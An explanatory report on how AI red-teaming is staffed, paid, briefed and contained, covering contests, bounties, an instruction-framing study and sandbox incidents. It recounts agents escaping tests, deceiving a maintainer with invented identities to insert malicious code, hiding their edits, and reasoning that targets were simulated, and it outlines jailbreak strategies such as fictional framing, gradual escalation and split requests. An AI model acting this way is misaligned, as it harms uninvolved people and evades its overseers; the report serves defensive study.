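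Testers from different places can also improve later tests. When OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4o's speech feature, the data included a wide range of voices and accents. The company used this data to build tests of how well the model performed with different speakers and how reliably it refused them.

Crowdworkers provide less variety than one would expect from their number, since a small minority may write most of the attacks, as happened in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. People with lived experience of a harm can add some of the missing variety. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may know the code words that a filter should catch, and may see danger in a cheerful reply about willpower that a security specialist would mark as harmless. These testers are also among the people most likely to find the material upsetting, so a company should recruit them only if it can support them.

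### Composing an outside team

OpenAI starts with what it doesn't yet know about a model and the threat models it wants testers to consider. Its staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results and know where to expect new abilities. Outside testers then narrow or widen those areas. Ahmad and colleagues recommend asking of each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

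OpenAI decides whom to recruit based on the harms it wants to test for. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. Within each group of testers, the company considers professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages. It may test a topic with a benchmark if it trusts the available one, and it may keep the work in-house if the law or trade secrets make outside testing impractical.

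These criteria will conflict in any team of limited size, and the ranked combinations of actor, harm and product surface can help decide which ones to prioritise. For example, to test whether its new voice mode encourages self-harm, the company adding voice and email to its chatbot could pair a crisis counsellor with people who have been through such a crisis, choosing speakers with a range of accents. To test whether a scammer can extract data by email, it needs security specialists, and their accents don't matter. It can rerun its old questions about medical advice without new testers, as long as a doctor reads the answers.

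Ahmad and colleagues warn that seeing a model early can also give outside testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A company that always invites the same academics therefore influences who publishes first.

Microsoft has gone further in looking for outside help, launching the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the most serious failures involve languages, regions or specialist fields that no internal team can fully cover. One part of the alliance is a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's own red-teaming. The other is gifts to 18 university labs on six continents for research on questions such as how attackers can manipulate AI systems and how AI can help defenders.

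The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't owe Microsoft any particular result. They also seem to be small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total was $450,000. A gift of $25,000 might pay for part of a doctoral student's year, but not for a large red-teaming exercise. The specialist network probably matters more for testing Microsoft's own models, though the announcement doesn't give the network's size or pay rates.

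### Paying for results

A salaried red-teamer earns the same whether or not they find a flaw. A *bounty* pays only for a flaw that meets stated conditions, and a contest gives prizes to whoever does best or succeeds first. Both attract people a company would never have thought to hire. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena, an online platform for red-teaming contests, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

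Anthropic has tried both approaches on its classifiers. Each time it asked testers for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. To qualify, the method had to produce detailed answers to every question on a list.

| | Bounty for invited hackers | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week, February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
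| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions | Eight questions, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four entrants passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

Anthropic ran the bounty with HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. The full research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, chosen for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. Fewer than half of those invited became active. The figure for hours is rough because it comes from surveys, which participants filled in for $50 each. Its 90 percent confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

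Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public challenge. Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day, and four entrants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days. A team of two found the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic also paid two entrants who had passed every question but hadn't qualified for the announced prizes, bringing the total paid to $55,000.

That is about $15 for every hour the entrants worked, but 335 of the 339 received nothing. Anthropic got a lot of testing for its money, and the entrants risked working for free. This may suit a hobbyist, but a specialist with other offers might prefer a fee.

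The bounty and the public challenge differed too much to show whether the public did better than the invited hackers. The two groups answered different questions, and the prototype in the bounty was harder to get past because it blocked more. It refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic doubted it would be practical. The public challenge gave entrants an automatic grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have watched for suspicious accounts and responded.

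A later version did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. But testers spent less than half as long attacking this version as entrants had spent on the public challenge, which may explain part of the improvement.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes, its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Entrants attack AI agents, systems that browse the web and act for a user, through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a forum post. Gray Swan planned to add scenarios each week until 2 November. The attacks take place in simulated environments, and the company bans anyone who ignores an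 agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

Setting up these attacks takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. In the first contest, in September 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team the leading models. Judging by its chat channel, the Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it. A contest that loses its best entrants will produce fewer jailbreaks even if the models are no safer, so sponsors should ask who took part before treating a low score as evidence of safety.

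AI contests also compete with other kinds of hacking for skilled people. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers more than $20 million in the year to June 2026 for security flaws of all kinds. The average was about $36,000 per paid researcher, and the largest reward was $200,000. Someone with the skills to attack ordinary software may reasonably decide that attacking chatbots doesn't pay well enough.

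### The people who do it for a living

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Five were full-time red-teamers inside technology companies, and three were engineers who did red-teaming alongside their main job. Two worked for outsourcing firms and five were university researchers. The others were a product manager and an outside expert in crisis management. Teams ranged from 4 to 50 people, and most had 10 or fewer. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and none had more than four years.

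One of them described a typical day. He reads about new AI tools and threats, plans tests with his colleagues, sets up the test environment and simulates attacks. He then writes a report that suggests improvements. In traditional security work, suggesting improvements is the job of the *blue team*, which defends the system that the red team attacks. In several of the organisations, the same people did both jobs.

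Having the same people test and repair a system saves money, and a tester who understands the defences can probably suggest a fix that works. But testers who have to repair every flaw they find have a reason to find fewer. When the teams were separate, the red team was often much weaker than the defenders. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Interviewees also described psychological strain and pressure from managers to let the defenders win.

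The study provides only limited evidence about the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. Its sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly by asking interviewees for introductions. Several interviewees worked on products for shopping, fashion or social media, and some tested against lists of banned keywords, a method shaped by Chinese regulation. The laboratories can afford dedicated teams and outside experts. One interviewee drew this contrast herself, saying that a leader like Microsoft strongly emphasizes security while companies trying to catch up mainly want to avoid mistakes.

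Insiders in other countries probably have the same narrow view, since it comes from working closely with developers. A lab that combines red-team and blue-team duties would also face the same conflict of interest, however much it paid its staff.

People can get into red-teaming in several ways. The new Arena offers year-round challenges for beginners and certificates that participants can use to show their skills, and Gray Swan invites top performers to work on tests for clients. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience, though he stands to benefit from attracting newcomers. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft's AI red team offered training to everyone in Zero Day Quest, the company's hacking contest.

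Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 uses the phrase "professional red-teamers". There are so many routes into the job that it is hard to know what a developer means by this. The phrase could refer to specialists who break models full time and have a record of doing it well, or to anyone who was paid to test. No licence or standard exam separates the two. The difference matters because readers may take "professional" as a sign that the testing was thorough, when even a paid tester may be less creative and persistent than a determined attacker.

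According to VentureBeat, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 reported more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers. That is an average of about 12 hours each, which is enough for an expert to check some answers in her own field but not much time to develop a new kind of attack. A better description would also include how unevenly the testers shared those hours, whether the company paid them by the hour or by result, and what they had broken before.

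### Who pays and who may publish

Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers make results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. But the developer usually chooses and pays the testers. Gray Swan, for example, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, takes sponsorship from some of the same companies and publishes comparisons of models on its website. These ties don't mean its results are wrong. A testing firm would soon lose its reputation if it missed obvious flaws, though it might also lose clients if its findings embarrassed them.

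Government institutes don't have clients to lose, but they usually depend on companies for access to unreleased models and may develop testing methods with them. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced that the company would work with the American institute on shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing. Microsoft's extensive experience will probably improve the tests, but the company will also be helping to write tests that its own products may have to pass.

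Payment matters less if testers can publish what they find, but often the developer publishes the findings for them. Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but it also rated the incident as low severity. Readers could judge that rating better if they could also read the partner's own report.

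Confidentiality agreements typically forbid testers to reveal what they learned about a model, including how they broke it. Gray Swan, which runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without guardrails, vets participants and has them sign such agreements. Confidentiality is useful because a jailbreak that becomes public before the developer has dealt with it can help criminals. But a permanent ban also lets a company hide a problem it has decided not to fix. Computer security has a reasonable compromise, in which researchers give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing.

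Uninvited testers have signed nothing and can publish what they like, but they have less protection than invited ones. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. The company replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The two sides could disagree because they had no rules about what counted as success, as a contest would.

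An uninvited tester may also break a company's terms of service, and the company can close her account. In the United States she might worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it would cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech. Many bounty programmes protect their own participants with a *safe harbour*, a written promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules.

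### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who work with outside testers have to decide how much they can share, and in October 2026 this became a public dispute at OpenAI. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. By 1 October OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

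OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose the specific violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

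The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The three researchers' open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni, who was working with other companies on safety commitments, said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

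Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the researchers are defending their own conduct and OpenAI hasn't published the evidence for its decision. A company has to control what its employees share, even with an evaluator it has invited. But if employees don't know where the limits are, they will probably tell outside testers less than they should, and the testing will suffer.

Korbak and colleagues write that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". They ask OpenAI to explain clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also ask it to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI maintains that its policies were already clear. If so, publishing them could settle part of the dispute.

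## Writing the instructions and setting the conditions

The instructions a company gives its testers affect which problems they find. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022 a one-line goal and a lot of freedom, while entrants in its 2025 public challenge had eight fixed questions. The two groups were very unlikely to find the same problems, even though both were red-teaming Anthropic's systems.

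### What goes into the brief

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model and its known limits, its existing safeguards and the risks to concentrate on. They may also explain how to use the interface and record results. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. For more structured tests, it may set the threat model and the reporting format in advance.

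A brief should also state what counts as success and what testers must not do. Take the company that is adding an email connection to its chatbot and wants to know whether a scammer could use it to steal private data. Its brief might contain the following:

| Item | What the testers read |
|---|---|
| Target harm | The assistant sends private data to someone who shouldn't have it |
| Success | At least one of the fake customer records we planted arrives at the test address |
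| Examples | Summaries of two attacks that worked on an earlier version |
| Forbidden actions | Emailing outside addresses, using real people's data, attacking our servers |
| Time | Twelve hours, spread over two weeks |
| Version | The version we plan to release, with filters on, and a second copy with filters off |
| Report | Every message in order, the number of tries, a severity rating and the reason for it |
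| When to stop | If real customer data appears, stop and phone the named contact |

Without a definition of success, one tester might report that the assistant revealed the name of a folder, while another might report only a completed fraud. The fake records make success easy to check and keep real customers out of the test. The list of forbidden actions protects outsiders and lets the testers show later that they stayed within what the company allowed.

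OpenAI asks its testers to record each prompt and response, the type of harm and a risk level, along with notes on how they chose that level. The notes matter because a lawyer and a hobbyist may mean different things by "high". Ahmad and colleagues expect these records to become more detailed as models hold longer conversations and use more tools.

How testers access the model affects what they can find. Through an API, a connection for computer programs, they can send large numbers of prompts automatically. The ordinary product is better for seeing what users will see. OpenAI has also used special feedback platforms that display several responses to the same prompt side by side, which is useful because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

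CSET examined 23 software tools for red-teaming and related tests. Some run a fixed set of prompts. Others, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), let a team design its own tests but require it to write code. A team of doctors without a programmer may therefore test only what the tool's developers had in mind. CSET also warns that summary figures hide the differences between individual responses, so a team should choose a tool that saves the full log.

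### Which version to test

Red-teamers often attack a slightly different model from the one the public gets, because developers keep training the model and adding safeguards until shortly before release. Developers have to decide when during this process to give testers access.

Testing an early version gives the developer time to respond to the findings. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that the findings may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model or added protections. Early versions also don't always give helpful or representative answers.

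Tests on an early version of a model can mislead in two ways. Testers may find that the early version helps with fraud, and the developer may then train it to refuse before release. This makes the report out of date, but the mistake is fairly harmless. It is more dangerous if the early version fails at a harmful task and the released one, after more training, succeeds. Finding no harmful behaviour in an early version is therefore weak evidence that the final model is safe.

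Testing a nearly finished model avoids much of this problem but leaves little time to fix anything. If testers find a serious flaw a week before launch, the company has to delay or accept the risk, and its managers will be tempted to decide that the flaw isn't serious.

Most developers would do best to test at both stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. They should also save every prompt that worked and rerun it on the version they intend to release. Rerunning prompts takes little time, but it can only catch flaws testers have already found, so developers should reserve some of the testers' hours for new attacks on the final version. The report should name the exact version tested and list what changed afterwards.

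### An experiment on instructions

Psychologists have found that people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented, which they call the *framing effect*. Michael Feffer and colleagues examine whether instructions affect red-teaming in a similar way in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026).

They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions:

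| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, a brief explanation, or detailed categories with criteria |
| Expertise | No requirement, or licensed professionals |
| Target | A text chatbot, or an agent already in use |
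| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits |
| Role | Writing prompts only, or separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no label afterwards, or a score that guides the next attempt |
| Reporting format | Free-form, or a fixed template |
| Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a fixed number of attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together at an event, or each tester working separately |
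| Incentives | Payment, prizes, or an appeal to help make AI safer |

Instructions for people usually begin with the objective and often list things not to do. Instructions for AI attackers typically assign the model a role, such as expert red-teamer, and often assert that ethical limits don't apply to it. The review could cover only public reports, some of which mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

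The researchers took five instruction texts, all written for people, from real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, AISI and KAIST, a South Korean university. An AI model rewrote each text nine times to cover three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the area, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed one added instructions for making ricin, a poison.

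The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attack prompts for each set. The prompts didn't work as first written, so the researchers had the model refine them automatically. They used the refined prompts against five open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks. The researchers had asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models but received no reply.

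Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and an attack succeeded if the response scored 6 or more. After excluding responses with technical failures, the researchers had 20,812 results to analyse. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produced a response judged harmful, varied with the level of detail as follows:

| Level of detail | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All areas |
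|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad area | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Narrower type of harm | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

With all areas combined, instructions at the middle level of detail were the least successful. But attacks for autonomy and physical harm became less successful with each step towards more detail, and only attacks for psychological harm became more successful again at the most detailed level. The best-defended models may react strongly to explicit dangers. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9 percent with broad instructions and 5.3 percent with instructions that named ricin.

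Success also dipped at medium length, with instructions succeeding 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for short ones and 19.2 percent for long ones. But after the researchers adjusted for other differences, short instructions did better than long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough.

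Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1 percent compared with 18.7 percent. The researchers think an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal.

They also compared the effects of changing the area of harm and changing the target model, measuring both in *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 percent to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively. Switching to another area of harm could therefore change a company's results nearly as much as testing a different model.

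### How far to trust the results

The comparison of odds is only rough, partly because "typical" here means one standard deviation, which the researchers estimated from just three areas of harm and five models. Three of the models came from Mistral and two from the GLM family. A more varied group that included the best-defended commercial models would probably differ more. Looking for a different harm is also a different task, so the figure of 1.24 doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The corresponding figure for the choice of source text was 1.16, not counting the effects of examples and definitions.

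Differences in the instructions also accounted for little of the variation in whether attacks worked. Length, detail, examples and definitions together explained about 6 percent of it, and adding the area of harm, the source text and the target model raised this to about 10 percent.

The findings on detail are the most reliable because the researchers varied the level of detail themselves. But they tried only one specific harm in each area, so the higher success rate for psychological harm could mean that detail helps, or just that models are poorly protected against that particular harm.

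The findings on examples and definitions are observational, because the researchers compared texts that already had examples with texts that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. Judging from the overall success rates, only two of the five texts had examples. Those two may also have differed from the rest in tone, layout or subject, and running thousands more attacks with the same five texts couldn't show which difference mattered. The finding on length has the same weakness, since length depended partly on the original text.

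The attackers were also AI models, which may matter most for the result on definitions. The definition was in the attacker's instructions, so any refusal it triggered directly would have come from the attacker. GLM-4.7-Flash was prone to refusing, so the researchers had to turn off its reasoning mode. A doctor who reads a definition of dangerous medical advice is unlikely to refuse to look for it, and might well find more with the definition than without it. The main patterns held when a leading commercial model was the attacker and when it was the target, so they aren't specific to one small model. But the researchers acknowledge that simulations can't replace studies of human testers.

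One AI judge scored every response, so any consistent mistake it made could have affected all the comparisons. A hundred attacks could produce 22 successes that all use the same trick to get the same harmful answer, while another hundred produce 14 successes that reveal ten different problems. The developer would learn more from the second hundred, despite the lower success rate. Examples might easily cause such repetition because they give an attacker something to copy.

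Broad instructions may look better than they are, because an attacker who can choose any physical harm can choose an easy one. A company worried about ricin needs to know how often its model helps with ricin, even if the success rate is low.

### Drafting and disclosing

The study still supports the advice that a company should try several versions of its instructions before settling on one, since rewriting them is far cheaper than building a stronger attacker or hiring more testers. It could, for example, give a small group of testers an open brief and another group a specific one.

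The company could also give examples to only half of the testers in each group and compare how many different problems each half finds. If the testers with examples mostly produce variations on them, the company can hold the examples back until testers run out of ideas. Human testers should probably keep their definitions of harm, because they need them to recognise a finding. If the attacker is an AI, the company could try giving the definition only to the judge.

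A company comparing two models, or two versions of one model, should give testers the same instructions for both. Otherwise, a lower success rate for testers may reflect worse instructions rather than a safer model. If testers find few problems in some area, the company should check what it asked them to look for before concluding that the area is safe.

Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. They recommend that developers publish the instructions or, where the exact text could help attackers, describe them along the thirteen dimensions. This needn't take long. The company testing its email connection could write:

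"Twenty paid security specialists each spent 12 hours trying to make the assistant email planted customer records to a test address. We gave them two examples and a one-sentence definition of success. They worked separately and could not use real data or contact anyone outside the test. They tested the 3 March version with filters on and off. We changed the filters afterwards and reran only the successful attacks."

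A reader would learn from this that nobody has made new attacks on the final filters, which a success rate alone would not reveal.

### Keeping agents inside the test

Rules of conduct work fairly well on people, who can lose a contract or a career by breaking them, but are much less dependable with AI agents. A chatbot's harmful answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. An agent can run code, open accounts and send messages itself, so testing one can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test.

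AISI faced this problem in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, it was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure the models' best performance, staff gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. They later found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had gone beyond their task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one agent's sustained activity, so the count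 is a poor measure of how often either model would do this.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them to run malicious code. In another case, an agent left public offers to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used both.

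AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them had depended on alert people. The agents had used the internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and hadn't broken out of their sandbox.

The institute's instructions were part of the problem. In some runs, staff had set up the prompt incorrectly, and the agent concluded that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed those instructions. But agents also broke out of their role in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

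In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that it would have been enough for the institute to add a rule against harming real people. They recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were also simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A model that persuades itself its targets aren't real can get around such a rule without openly rejecting it.

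The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran, and design them on the assumption that an agent might go beyond its task. The design changes included checking that agents could solve each challenge in the intended way. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI (2026) later added that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

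Anthropic had similar trouble with an outside tester. The two misunderstood each other about whether a sandbox had internet access, which it did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. In one incident, malicious code that everyone thought was contained reached the public internet, where 15 systems downloaded it. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed them in August with new safeguards.

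In response to the summer's incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, monitoring and stop conditions. Developers and testers should put these terms in writing, but the document can be wrong about what the machine running the test can do. Before an agent starts, someone should try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails.

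The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions, give it passwords and keys that soon expire, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Monitoring is also limited, because an agent can do damage before anyone reads an alert. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough".

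Tight containment can make a test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent cut off from the internet may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the tools into the sandbox beforehand, or by allowing downloads from a short list of sites while blocking everything the agent tries to send out. Containment is easier for the company testing its email assistant. Its brief already forbids emailing outside addresses, but the company should also use a mail server that can deliver only to test accounts.

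## Designing attempts to elicit harm

Once a company has written the brief and secured the test environment, the testers decide what to type. Good testers guess at a weakness, try to exploit it, study the reply, change one thing and try again. When an attempt works, they vary it to find out how general the problem is.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a company sells a hiring assistant to small businesses and wants to test it for biased advice. A tester first asks whether a café should avoid hiring mothers of young children. The assistant declines, explains that this would be discrimination and offers to help write fair criteria.

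The assistant refused, so it evidently recognises this kind of bias when somebody states it openly. She guesses that it may miss the same bias when it is unstated. She writes CVs for two equally experienced baristas. One has worked without a break, while the other spent the last two years at home with a child. When she asks whom to interview, the assistant picks the first because that barista's experience is more recent.

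That could be bias, but an employer may reasonably care about recent experience. To separate the two explanations, the tester changes one detail and says the second barista spent those two years travelling. The assistant now rates the candidates equally. The gap is as long as before, so the reason for it seems to have affected the earlier ratings.

She still has to rule out other explanations. The assistant may favour whichever CV comes first, so she swaps their order. She starts a new conversation each time, because earlier messages affect later answers. She also repeats each version, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

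Then she varies the attempt that worked, replacing the mother with a father, the barista with an accountant and the child with a sick parent. Suppose the assistant marks down mothers and fathers in every job, but stops when she asks it to justify its choice. The company now knows that the fault concerns childcare breaks and appears when an employer wants a quick answer. This helps its engineers much more than a single unfair reply would.

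A tester can also use refusals to work out which safeguard she has run into. A stock message that appears however she words the request probably comes from a filter, while a refusal that discusses the request probably comes from the model. An answer that helps with everything except one step shows roughly where the limit is. She should also check which model replied. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request on most interfaces, the request is passed to an older model, Opus 4.8.

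Changing one thing at a time is slow, and some weaknesses appear only when several conditions coincide. A tester who is making no progress can change many things at once and, if something works, undo the changes one by one.

### The first jailbreakers

Many of these methods began as a hobby. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly in their own time. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was new. They approached the most active people in online discussions and asked them to suggest others. The group included engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

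Most of the people who attacked the models did it out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses, and some wanted a job or an audience. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press attention, was the most serious danger. They more often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of hijacking any product that takes instructions in ordinary language.

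Inie and colleagues sorted what these people did into 35 techniques and 12 strategies, which fall into five groups:

- *Language* strategies change the form of the request, for example by writing it in code.
- *Rhetorical* strategies use persuasion, such as starting with a small request and building up.
- *Possible worlds* strategies describe a setting where different rules apply.
- *Fictionalising* strategies ask for a poem, a game or a character's words.
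- *Stratagems* include asking for the same response again and asking the model itself how to get past a refusal.

One interviewee, more systematic than most, drew up a grid with identity characteristics, such as race, age and body type, along one side and 10 to 20 angles of attack along the other. He then looked for the intersections where the model failed most. Another said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Most of the others had no orderly way of recording their prompts and results, though many thought they should have one.

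The study is a good record of how skilled enthusiasts thought, but it didn't measure how often any technique worked. It also missed some perspectives. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part.

### Why these approaches can work

Many attacks change the context of a request. A tester might ask the hiring assistant to write lines for a prejudiced manager in a training film, or claim to be a lawyer collecting examples of illegal advice. Whether an answer is acceptable often depends on the context, and the model usually can't check whether the context is real. Models also learn from a great deal of fiction, so they tend to continue a scene in character. The tester still has to judge whether the result is a real failure. A film about discrimination needs a prejudiced manager, so writing his lines would not be a failure, but ranking actual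 applicants by his standards would be.

A tester can also escalate gradually. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed would ask a model how to get more paper clips, then a thousand tons of them, then more still, until it explained how to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips. Each request was only slightly stranger than the last and seemed to follow naturally from the model's earlier answers. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of them. A tester of the hiring assistant might start with punctuality, then move to unplanned absences and then to family commitments.

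An indirect request asks for the forbidden content in another form, like the book club quiz that revealed the murderer. A split request divides the task into parts that each look harmless. The tester could ask for a scoring formula that rewards unbroken employment and, in a separate conversation, have the assistant apply it to a set of CVs. Neither conversation mentions parents, and a safeguard that checks only one can't detect the combined effect. OpenAI reports that it has improved how its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handle context across conversations.

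Prompts in languages other than English can expose gaps because developers have done much of their testing in English. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that most of its own red-teaming had been in English, and worked with a Singaporean government agency on tests in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. A more capable model may be easier to attack this way. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that an attacker and a model can converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Pictures and sound raise similar problems, since a text filter may not read the words in an image. A photograph on a CV also shows the applicant's apparent age and race, even if the text leaves them out.

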